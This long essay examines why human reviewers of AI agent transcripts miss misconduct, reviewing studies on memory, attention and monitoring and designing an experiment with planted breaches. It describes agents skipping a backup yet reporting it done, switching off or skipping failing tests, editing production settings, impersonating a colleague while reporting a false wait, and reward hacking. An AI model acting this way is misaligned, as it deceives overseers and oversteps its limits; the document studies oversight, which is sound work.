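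Ordinary transcript review therefore guarantees none of the five conditions. An organisation could easily meet the third and fifth by warning reviewers and recording their first answers. It could meet the fourth for questions that reviewers answer before they see the closing report or talk to a colleague. The first two would require a purpose-built memory test.

Confidence can still predict accuracy when conditions aren't pristine, and Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) warn against reading Wixted and Wells as saying otherwise. They also agree that a witness's first statement of confidence is likely to be more informative than one made weeks or months later, when other information may have changed the witness's confidence. For the same reason, a reviewer's confidence before reading the closing report is probably more useful than their confidence in the final verdict.

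Confidence about routine steps is suspect for another reason. In a fair lineup, an innocent person has no particular reason to seem familiar, so a witness who picks one will often feel unsure. A backup that the agent never made does seem familiar, so a reviewer who misremembers one may feel sure of it, as Bransford and Franks's participants felt sure of the sentence they had never heard. Confidence is probably a better guide to unusual steps, such as switching off a test, though nobody has tested this in people reading transcripts.

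## What studies of people checking AI agents have found

People who check the work of AI agents can also be confident and wrong. In the studies closest to transcript review, participants watched an agent work or inspected its output, and researchers looked at which faults they missed. A person may miss a fault because of memory, attention (not noticing something on the screen), effort (deciding that looking further isn't worth the trouble), or skill (not knowing what to test or what a result means). None of these studies was designed to separate the four causes, so the explanations here are inferences from what people did.

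### Six short programming tasks

In the most detailed of these experiments, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent to write six small functions, such as one that adds up a gym member's charges. They could reread the task brief at any time, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each function had to pass automated checks before they could hand it over, and they were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

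The researchers controlled what the agent produced. For each participant, two functions were correct, and two failed the checks and had a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent defect, an error that the visible checks do not reveal. In the charges task, for example, the function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In another task, the function merged back-to-back classes in the same room, when it should have merged only overlapping ones.

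Participants readily spotted the visible failures but resolved only 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of three tasks. After seeing how their solutions to those tasks had done, they resolved 18 of 35 in the second round (one participant did not attempt the last task).

That left 43 silent defects unresolved, and in 34 of those cases the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high for missed defects as for resolved ones, and it hardly fell after people learned their first results. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. But these ratings were useful mainly for comparing checks by the same person, because people who generally called themselves thorough did not check more than others. A manager might therefore learn more by asking a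 reviewer "Did you check this run more carefully than usual?" than by asking how confident they are.

### Where the checking went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues traced every silent-defect task through the participant's messages, test runs and edits. In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant did more than the compulsory checks, so participants rarely just accepted the code. The table shows where the 43 unsuccessful attempts stopped. The last column is an interpretation, not something the researchers measured.

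| Where the attempt stopped | Tasks | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 | Effort |
| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 | Skill or effort |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 | Skill |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 | Skill or attention |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | Skill |

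In 34 of the 43 cases, the participant never produced any evidence of the defect. Evidence of the refund error was easy to get by entering a charge and then an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero but did not. A general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code, might not have exposed the error.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Greater effort could explain the difference, but so could the work of fixing a defect once it was found. The averages for individual tasks suggest that time alone was not enough, since more time is little help to someone who never thinks to test two classes that share a boundary. People spent 8.7 minutes on the back-to-back classes, where only one in 12 resolved the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the refunds, where nine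 in 12 did.

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. The rate was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In the second round, people checked no more often but were better at recognising the defects, perhaps because the first results had shown them what kind of mistake to expect. Some also chose not to try very hard, including one participant who explained that the tasks "felt low stakes".

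Memory may have contributed in a way the experiment could not detect. One brief required the function to treat "HIIT" and "hiit" as the same label. A participant who remembered only the gist, that duplicate labels should be merged, would have had no reason to test labels that differed only in capitalization. The researchers recorded when people reopened the brief but did not ask what they remembered of it.

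### Alertness after a visible failure

When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. Over the whole experiment, people caught about two in five silent defects, whether the defects came before or after the visible failure.

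The failure probably made the participants suspicious, and one success reassured them. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, since few people would forget a failed check within ten minutes. If reviewers react the same way, someone startled when the database agent switches off a test at step 260 might read the next few steps closely but relax before the agent opens the outside file at step 310. This is speculative because the result comes from only six people, but it would be easy to test.

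### Three web tasks at once

The programming participants inspected code, and only some of what the agent said about it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave people something more like a transcript. Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, shows its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. In the first of their three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, used it for three tasks at the same time. They had to put a pizza in an online shopping basket, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. (The two later studies tested other ways of displaying the record.)

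Among the finished attempts, the person and the agent together got 1 of 9 wrong on the pizza task, 5 of 10 on the recipe task and 10 of 12 on the aquarium task. These figures combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to correct them, so they don't measure how often people missed the agent's errors.

The aquarium task comes closest to one. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed. Divided attention best explains why the other three missed it, since they had two other tasks running and a log that participants found wordy and repetitive. None of the three who noticed reached the correct answer, and they wanted to handle the aquarium's daily price changes in different ways. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed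 this, one because of a question from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the log falsely stated that three items were in the basket. The participant believed the log without checking the browser, where the basket held only two. Trust and the effort of checking can explain this mistake without any failure of memory. A second participant realised that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

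Other participants saw a fault and did not mind it. One noticed that the agent had returned five of the six recipes and thought five was probably good enough. Counting this as a missed error would wrongly imply that the participant had not noticed it.

The only hint of a memory problem is in what people said about returning to a run after doing something else. One participant said that if they didn't check immediately, "it's hard for me to go back." They may have forgotten the earlier steps or found the log awkward to search, and probably both.

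Both experiments were small and used tasks that took minutes. The errors were honest mistakes, either planted by the researchers or made by the agent. Neither experiment tested memory, and because nearly everything that mattered was on the screen or a click away, memory had little opportunity to fail. The results are good evidence that limited attention, effort and skill cause reviewers to miss errors on short tasks, but they don't show how many more errors reviewers would miss because of memory in a run of 400 steps.

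### Following the agent's path

A reviewer who follows an agent step by step sees mainly what the agent looked at. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment on this with 22 people and 16 websites. Each site contained a manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box to share the user's data. Participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the other eight, which they could pause or reject.

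People fell for fewer tricks when supervising Operator than when working alone. With the ticked boxes, for example, 80% of those supervising avoided the trap, compared with 33% of those working alone. Some of this improvement may come from Operator itself, which the researchers chose because it resisted such designs best. People also tended to stop a task whenever the agent did something unexpected, which protected them from tricks they had not identified.

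Asked after each task, people reported no awareness of a manipulative design 66% of the time when supervising an agent and 59% of the time when working alone. The gap is small, but the interviews suggest a reason for it. Several people had looked only at the product the agent selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." These people never took in the information, so this is a failure of attention that no memory technique could fix.

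In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people oversee agents on live websites in four different ways. The method of oversight affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected the ones they could see. Interviews suggested that people stepped in when a moment seemed to call for their judgement. A reviewer might likewise read and understand the line in which the database agent edits the production settings without realising that it requires a decision.

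Developers often pay less attention than the participants in these experiments. For *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and when they looked at its log or reasoning, they mostly glanced over it. They did most of their checking afterwards. Some checked strictly, and one read and approved every line of code. But several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and judged the work partly by how good the plan looked.

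A developer with this habit would believe from the plan at step 12 alone that the database agent had made its backup, without falsely remembering the command. An observer couldn't tell this mistake from a false memory, and interviews can't show how often either occurs. In this case the habit is best explained as a way to save effort, since the developers knew that agents make mistakes and were trying to review well enough in the time they had.

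### What users remember of past failures

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from users' Reddit posts and sorted them into 23 types. In 11.5% of the descriptions, the agent had departed from the expected course, often from a plan the user had approved. One user asked an agent to make failing tests pass and found that it had marked them to be skipped, much as the database agent does at step 260.

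Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, in what is the closest thing to a memory test in the research on agents. Participants first described, without prompting, a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Each then read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 types and said whether the same thing had ever happened to them.

Only 36 of the 73 people described a specific failure of the kind the researchers meant, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. When people read the scenarios, each type was recognised by at least one person. How often people mentioned a type unprompted was unrelated to how often they recognised it. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about agents that flatter their users had experienced this, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

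Memory is a good explanation here, because a scenario cues recall much better than an open question does. Reviewers who are asked "Did anything go wrong?" may therefore not recall problems that a list of specific faults would bring to mind.

There are two reasons not to read too much into the gap. The opening question asked for a single experience, so people had no reason to mention every kind of failure they knew. Also, nobody could check whether the recognised failures had happened. A plausible scenario about a flattering agent may feel familiar to anyone who uses one, just as the routine actions felt familiar to students in the lecture experiment. Without scenarios known to be false for a given participant, we can't tell from the survey whether people recalled more real failures or just had more false alarms.

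The types of failure that participants rated as most serious were generally the ones they rated as hardest to notice, such as agents getting around security controls. Only 5 of 17 people said they had experienced that failure, which may be partly because some users never discovered it. The ratings are opinions and don't measure how often people notice failures. Mittal and colleagues found that people who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who merely thought it plausible, as one would expect if people can report only the failures they noticed.

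### Readers with the full record and fixed questions

Annotators, who label transcripts for research, work under better conditions than most users because they usually have the complete record, written rules and a list of questions. For *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, two of the researchers independently read ten complete customer-service conversations and answered six questions about each. The questions included whether the agent's statements about what it had done matched the tool results, and whether it had made any other change without the user's explicit agreement. The two readers agreed on all 60 answers.

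Ten conversations is a small sample, and both readers had helped design the study. Their agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two people with the same expectations can make the same mistake. Still, these questions would expose the false backup claim and the edit to the production settings, and each points the reader to a particular place in the record.

Larger exercises have also found high agreement on questions about a whole run. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students used a checklist, the action history and screenshots to judge whether computer-using agents had completed their tasks. Pairs of students agreed on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. In *hacktrace* (2026), an outside annotator checked 305 coding runs for cheating without seeing the existing labels, and matched them 97% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that a person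 can recognise misconduct in a transcript. But the annotator knew to look for cheating, followed written guidelines and had an AI model to help interpret the code. Ordinary reviewers may not have these advantages.

Reviewers agree less when they judge individual steps. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), trained annotators marked each wrong step in long failed runs and gave evidence for it. Their agreement score was 0.54, which is moderate. Agreement can be lower still when people interpret an agent's reasoning. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) examines reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Two annotators agreed on 93% of 120 judgements overall, but their agreement scores were only 0.33 and 0.44 on two small sets of reasoning records, where they decided whether the model had described its cheating. These disagreements need not involve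 memory, because two people can interpret the same passage differently even while looking at it.

Reviewers can also do less work when they have easy access to someone else's answer. For *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one of the researchers reviewed 90 transcripts with a program's labels visible. In 67 cases, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately. This agreement is weak evidence of what the reviewer would have found without seeing the labels, though the labels may well have been right.

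Giving people a full transcript also doesn't ensure that they read it. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), 18 software-engineering students judged whether an update to an agent had preserved its earlier behaviour. They saw the changed code alone, the code with three raw transcripts, or the code with automatic tests and their results. The transcripts improved their judgements, but the tests improved them more. The median decision took 95 seconds with the code alone, 83 seconds with the transcripts and 61 seconds with the tests. Nobody reads three long transcripts closely in 83 seconds, so the students probably skimmed them for something useful, and the effort of reading explains this better than memory does.

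A patient reader of a failed run's record would often find evidence of the error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The error typically first appeared less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had already labelled, the model placed the origin of the error before the step those people had called decisive. The people may still have been right, because they were looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run, which can come after the first error.

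In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who read only those turns would be misled into thinking that the agent had asked Turner and that Turner had not replied.

### Professional reviewers and deliberate misconduct

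People who review agents for a living have more practice than students and more reason to be careful. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks and then study the outputs and logs. Some runs appeared complete until closer review showed that the agent had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Experts can catch such problems, but this kind of fieldwork can't show how many they miss, because nobody knows how many there are in total.

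Reviewers can be tested by planting misconduct in transcripts and counting how often they report it. AI companies already have reviewers who read transcripts flagged by an automated monitor. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish the share of planted attacks that reach these reviewers and the share that the reviewers then escalate. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is not very reassuring if the employees catch only the obvious cases.

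## Telling a failure to remember from a failure to notice

Planting misconduct in transcripts would show how often reviewers miss it, but not why. A reviewer who doesn't mention the production settings in their verdict on the database run may have forgotten the edit at step 140, or may never have noticed the word "production".

These two reviewers need different help. Good notes, or a list of the steps they had marked, would remind the reviewer who forgot the edit. The reviewer who never noticed it had no reason to write anything down, so a better record of what they read would not help.

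A reviewer who misses something once might miss it again on a second look. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. In one condition, they missed a target both times in 17.8% of displays, more than random slips would produce. Some targets are apparently hard to see every time, and step 140 might be like that for a reviewer who expects an edit to the test settings.

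Psychologists have studied several reasons why people fail to notice or report something in plain view. Four of them seem relevant to transcripts.

### A wrong word that fits the context

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", even if they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson published the first study of this "Moses illusion" in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be impossible to answer, then asked four questions that contained a wrong name or word. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants who knew the relevant facts still answered 52.3% of these questions as if nothing were wrong. For the ark question alone, the figure was 80%, according to The Conversation.

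The rate at which people missed the wrong name fell to 26.5% when they judged statements that began with it, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark". Nobody missed the error when the name was "Nixon", so the wrong word has to resemble the right one to go unnoticed.

Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people miss wrong words in questions just because they are being polite or lazy. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a wrong word, and always offered "can't say" as an option. The students missed the wrong word in 49% of the altered questions. Some may not have known the relevant facts, since other students at the university knew only about 70% of them. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers only slightly reduced how often they missed the error.

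People don't seem to skip the wrong word either. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes an earlier experiment that timed reading word by word. If anything, people spent longer on the wrong word when they failed to notice the error. Studying the correct facts beforehand helped them answer faster but did not help them catch the errors. Kamas and colleagues conclude that readers check only whether a word matches their knowledge closely enough, and that "Moses" often does because he, like Noah, is a biblical figure.

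A reviewer who expects a file name to contain "test" could miss the word "production" in the same way, even if they could recite the rule about production settings.

Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people who had overlooked an error were more likely to use it later to answer a general knowledge question. A memory test at the end of a transcript would therefore show that a reviewer held a false belief, but not that it began as a failure to notice an error.

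### Faults that rarely appear

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in displays that were a little like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the rare targets but had already pressed the "no target" key out of habit. They tested 20 people on a similar task and gave half of them a key for correcting their previous answer.

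| Displays with a target | Missed without a correction key | Missed with a correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With the key, rarity no longer had a statistically reliable effect, and many of the misses were therefore errors of response rather than perception. But haste can't explain all the misses, because Fleck and Mitroff acknowledge that people still missed many rare targets when Wolfe's group penalised them for answering too fast. Wolfe's group also tried seven remedies, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that only one worked. That remedy, mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

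*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest analysis so far, combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which may mean some weak results were never published. The effect was also larger when people learned after each answer whether they were right. Reviewers of transcripts seldom get such feedback, so rarity may affect them less than it affected people in the laboratory.

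Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends to professional work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites evidence that trained radiologists and security officers are susceptible to it. Fleck and Mitroff cite a radiology study that found no significant effect, but point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, whereas participants in their experiment spent less than three seconds on each display. A reviewer flicking through file listings is probably more like those participants than like a radiologist.

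Serious misconduct may well be rare enough that reviewers are more likely to miss it. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Transluce's two rates of severe overselling cover roughly the same range of frequencies.

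Planting faults might help reviewers notice other faults, but perhaps only those of the same kind. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) inserted extra displays with known targets and told people afterwards whether they were right. People then missed fewer rare targets, but the improvement was mainly for the type that appeared most often in the extra displays. If a company plants only false test results, its reviewers may improve mainly at spotting those.

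### Attention over a long session

Norman Mackworth showed in 1948 that people watching for occasional brief signals detect fewer of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

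Researchers still disagree about whether people become worse at distinguishing signals from everything else (a loss of sensitivity) or only more reluctant to report them. Most early studies pointed to reluctance, but a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of sensitivity, averaging 0.71 on a standardised scale. Klein and Feltmate describe two reasons to doubt that finding. False alarms are so rare in many of these studies that sensitivity is hard to estimate, and people may stop looking for a while, which can resemble a loss of sensitivity in the data.

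The signals in these experiments usually disappeared within moments. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection doesn't decline when signals stay in view, and a line in a transcript stays in view until the reader scrolls on. Reviewers can also slow down or take a break. The decline may therefore be weaker in transcript review, at least for people who look at each step properly before scrolling on.

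### A system that is usually right

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some people the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it changed every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse than the other group at catching missed malfunctions. When monitoring was their only task, people caught them very efficiently with either system.

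*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports in more detail on a 24-person version, which had 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. The unchanging system caught 14 of them for some people and 9 for others, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they monitored it. People with the changing system were soon catching more than 80% of its failures, while people with the unchanging system stayed well below that. People seem to have become complacent when the system's performance was constant, even if it was mediocre, though the groups were very small.

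A developer who does other work while an agent runs is in a similar position to the people in the simulator. An evaluator whose only task is to read the transcript is more like those who only monitored, and may be less likely to become complacent.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could separate these explanations from failures of memory by recording what reviewers notice while they read and testing what they remember afterwards. Each participant, ideally a working engineer, would read one transcript with a single planted breach and press a key whenever something seemed odd. The software would record how long each step stayed on the screen.

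Three conditions would vary at random, giving eight groups:

- The transcript either stays open during the verdict and the test or closes after reading.
- The reviewer gives a verdict in the same session or two days later.
- The reviewer either reads the agent's closing report just before the verdict or never sees it.

For the verdict, reviewers would list everything the agent did against its instructions. They would take a recognition test only afterward, because its questions could remind them of steps they had forgotten. The test would ask about routine and unusual steps, some present in the transcript and some absent. As in the lecture experiment on typical actions, the transcript would have two versions, so that a step present for half the reviewers is absent for the rest.

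If a reviewer marked the production edit but left it out of the verdict, they noticed it and then either forgot it or decided it was acceptable. To find out which, the experimenter could show reviewers their marks at the very end and ask why they included each one in the verdict or left it out.

Unmarked steps are harder to interpret. Suppose 40% of the reviewers who didn't mark the edit at step 140 later say it happened, but so do 40% of those whose transcript never contained it. The first group then has no usable memory of the edit, but may have had one earlier. Even a test right after they finish reading can't show whether they did, because they may have read step 140 an hour before. A separate group should therefore stop right after the step and say what the agent just did. If they can't, they failed to notice the edit. If they can but reviewers tested at the end can't, the memory has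 faded.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Marks during reading | Verdict and test | Most informative comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Reviewers mark the breach | Marked steps are missing from the verdict | Worse after two days, better with the transcript open |
| Filling gaps from a script | No mark for a missing step | "Yes" to absent routine steps, seldom to absent unusual ones | Worse after two days |
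| False closing report | No effect, as the report comes later | "Yes" to absent steps that the report claims | Only in groups that read the report |
| Wrong word that fits | Few marks despite normal reading time | Poor even when tested at once | Reviewers mark a word that clearly doesn't fit |
| Rarity | Few marks, whether right or wrong | Reviewers recognise steps they didn't mark | More marks after practice with frequent faults |
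| Declining attention | Fewer marks late in the transcript | Worst for late steps | The same step placed early or late |
| Over-reliance | Fewer marks and less time per step | Verdict follows the agent's account | Worse after a series of equally good runs |

The last three comparisons need additions to the basic design. Moving the breach earlier or later would be especially useful because forgetting should mostly affect early steps, while declining attention should mostly affect late ones. Practice transcripts before the main task could make faults seem common or the agent seem dependable.

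An open transcript should improve verdicts mainly for reviewers who half-remember something odd and go back to look for it. Reviewers who never noticed the edit could still find it once they reach the recognition test's question about production settings. If an open transcript improves test scores much more than verdicts, the main problem is probably that reviewers don't know what to look for.

A reviewer might write that the agent made a backup because they over-relied on the agent or because they have a false memory. The test should therefore also ask where they learned this, with "command output", "the agent's own statement" and "not sure" as options. A reviewer who knowingly trusted the agent should choose its statement, while one with a false memory may choose the command output.

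More than one explanation may be correct, even for a single reviewer. Someone might not notice that the backup was missing, then later falsely remember seeing one because of the report.

### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose 50% of reviewers detect the breach in one condition and 30% in another. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

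Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average, 0.4. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding a real one. The numerator is about 3.72 and the denominator is 0.04, so each group needs about 93 reviewers.

Eight groups of 93 would require 744 reviewers. Comparing everyone who read the report with everyone who didn't would take only about 186 in total, because each reviewer counts towards all three comparisons. But the more interesting questions are about combinations, such as whether a false report does more damage when the transcript is closed. Detecting a 20-point difference between two such effects takes about four times as many people, or roughly 744. Detecting a smaller effect, such as the difference between 50% and 40%, would take 388 reviewers per group.

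These figures assume one yes-or-no result per reviewer. The recognition test gives many answers per person, but they are not independent, since a careful reader tends to do well on all of them. If the correlation between one person's answers were 0.2, ten answers would be equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6 independent ones. Each group would then need about 27 people for the recognition test, but still 93 for the planted breach.

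A sensible first stage would be to test 186 people on the closing report alone, with the transcript closed and no delay.

### Building realistic transcripts

It is safest for experimenters to start with a real run and edit it as little as possible. Any change has to be consistent with the later steps. If they remove the backup command, they must also remove the backup file from every later directory listing, or an attentive reviewer will find a contradiction that a real run would not contain.

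The transcript length of 15,000 tokens is a compromise. It is about 11,000 words, or 45 minutes of reading at an ordinary speed. Reviewers' memory has more chance to fail than in the short programming tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues used, but the transcript is still less than half the median length in one of the coding collections described earlier.

Planting one breach per transcript, and none in some transcripts, would make the task closer to real review, where most runs contain nothing serious. Planting several in each would yield more data from each reviewer, but it would make misconduct seem common, and Bottoms and colleagues found that people caught more errors when errors were more common.

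An agent's step can be unusual but harmless, like writing its notes in Latin, or look routine but break a rule, like opening one more file outside the project folder. If every unusual step in the experiment also broke a rule, the results could not show whether reviewers remembered a step because it was unusual or because it broke a rule. Engineers who don't take part in the main study should rate how typical each step is.

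Finally, reviewers should say at the end what the rules were. Kamas and colleagues made a similar check in some of their experiments and counted only questions for which people knew the correct fact. Here, reviewers who have forgotten a rule from step 1 should instead form a separate category, because that is the kind of memory failure the experiment is meant to detect.

### Scoring false accusations

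An experiment by Kamas and colleagues shows how detection rates could mislead here without a count of false alarms. Some people only had to look for errors in questions, while others also had to answer the questions. Those who only looked for errors caught 62% of them, compared with 40% for the others, but they also wrongly objected to 11% of the sound questions, compared with 5% for the others.

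The formula for d′ (sensitivity) gives 1.53 for the people who only looked for errors and 1.39 for the others, which is a small difference. A second measure, the criterion, shows how reluctant people are to object:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The score for reluctance to object is 0.46 for those who only looked for errors and 0.95 for the others. Kamas and colleagues, using different measures, also concluded that the extra detections came mainly from a greater readiness to object. A tool that makes reviewers more suspicious could also look successful if nobody counted the false accusations.

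Very low false alarm rates also cause problems. Klein and Feltmate recount advice from 1970 to aim for a rate above 2% and to collect enough information to see how it changes with people's confidence. The absent steps in the recognition test should therefore be plausible enough that reviewers sometimes accept them, and reviewers should rate how sure they are of each answer. If a reviewer makes no false alarms, the z-score of the false alarm rate has no finite value. Caruso and colleagues followed the convention of replacing a rate of zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of absent items, so with ten absent items a rate of zero becomes 5%.

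A transcript has hundreds of innocent steps, and even a careless reviewer will mark only a small share of them while reading, so the number of wrong marks per transcript is easier to interpret than the share of innocent steps marked. Marks and verdicts should also have separate scores, because marking a step as odd is much milder than accusing the agent of misconduct.

Some accusations that look false will be correct, since a real run may contain faults that the experimenters never noticed. Two people who don't know which breach was planted should check every unexpected accusation against the transcript before anyone counts it as an error.

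## Which kinds of misbehaviour reviewers are likely to miss

Nobody has yet run an experiment like that, but existing research suggests which kinds of misconduct reviewers of agent transcripts will tend to miss. The eight predictions in the table below assume a reviewer who reads a run once from start to finish, reads the closing report last, and then rereads only the steps that seem to need it. Six concern misses. The other two are that reviewers should remember openly odd acts fairly well, and that suspicious reviewers may remember breaches that never happened.

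| What happened | Why the reviewer gets it wrong (or right) | Effect is stronger or weaker when | Evidence so far | Result that would refute it | What to check in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent left out a routine safeguard | The reviewer's script supplies the missing step | Stronger if the plan or closing report mentions the step; weaker if the reviewer is looking for it | Indirect: stories and a lecture | Reviewers "remember" absent routine steps no more often than absent unusual ones | The command, its output and when it ran |
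| A familiar step had one wrong detail | The reviewer keeps the gist and loses the detail | Stronger with lookalike names; weaker if the detail signals danger to the reviewer | Closest: people checking an agent's code, though not from memory | Reviewers reject a lookalike file name as reliably as an unrelated one | Exact paths, dates and values, next to the wording of the rule |
| The agent falsely claimed to have checked its work | The reviewer remembers the claim as a result | Stronger after a delay or many accurate reports; weaker after an early warning | Agents do make such claims, but their effect on reviewers' memory is an inference | Reviewers who read the claim report the check no more often than those who did not | The command that ran the check, and how many tests ran, failed or were skipped |
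| An early breach came before a success | The result makes the breach seem minor or irrelevant | Stronger if the breach did no visible harm; weaker if the reviewer noted a concern at the time | Indirect: medical decisions, gambles and mock trials | Reviewers report the same breach equally often after success and failure | Each rule in turn, using only what the agent knew at that step |
| A breach depended on two distant steps | The reviewer does not connect them | Stronger if each step looks harmless alone; weaker if the rule stays in view | Indirect, but a similar task: finding contradictions in short texts | Putting the rule next to the breach does not help | Every command that the rule covers |
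| An act occurred in one of several similar runs | The reviewer assigns it to the wrong run | Stronger with more runs of one task; weaker if the reviewer judges each run before opening the next | Indirect: four similar films | Reading four similar runs causes no more errors about one of them than reading that one alone | The run's name and the step number for every finding |
| The agent did something openly odd | The act stands out, so a reviewer who noticed it should remember it | Stronger if it interrupted the work; weaker if the reviewer sees it often | Mixed: better recognition, but not always better recall | Reviewers who noticed the act recognise it no better than a routine step | The steps that the reviewer marked, and what the agent did next |
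| The agent did nothing wrong, but the reviewer was suspicious | The reviewer fills gaps with the suspected motive | Stronger if the agent's reasons are vague; weaker if every accusation must cite a step | Indirect and thin: short stories and studies of belief | Suspicious reviewers make no more false accusations than others | The exact step, and the rule it supposedly broke |

### Missing safeguards and empty checks

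The database agent planned a backup, skipped it and then reported it as done, and this pattern may be common. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents skipped an average of 28% of their planned steps. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its closing report tended to resemble the plan instead of the recorded actions. The comparison covered only the types of action and their order, so it doesn't show that the reports were false. But it suggests that reviewers can't rely on a closing report to reveal a planned step that the agent skipped.

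A backup command in the transcript wouldn't prove that a usable backup exists either. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a healthcare practice's platform that a woman without formal software training built using coding agents. Several programs that monitored the platform's backups checked only that intermediate events had happened, not that a usable backup existed. Another program calculated a pass rate using only the checks that had returned a result, so if two of ten checks never ran and the other eight passed, it would give 100% instead of 80%. The database agent's claim that all tests pass likewise leaves out the switched-off test.

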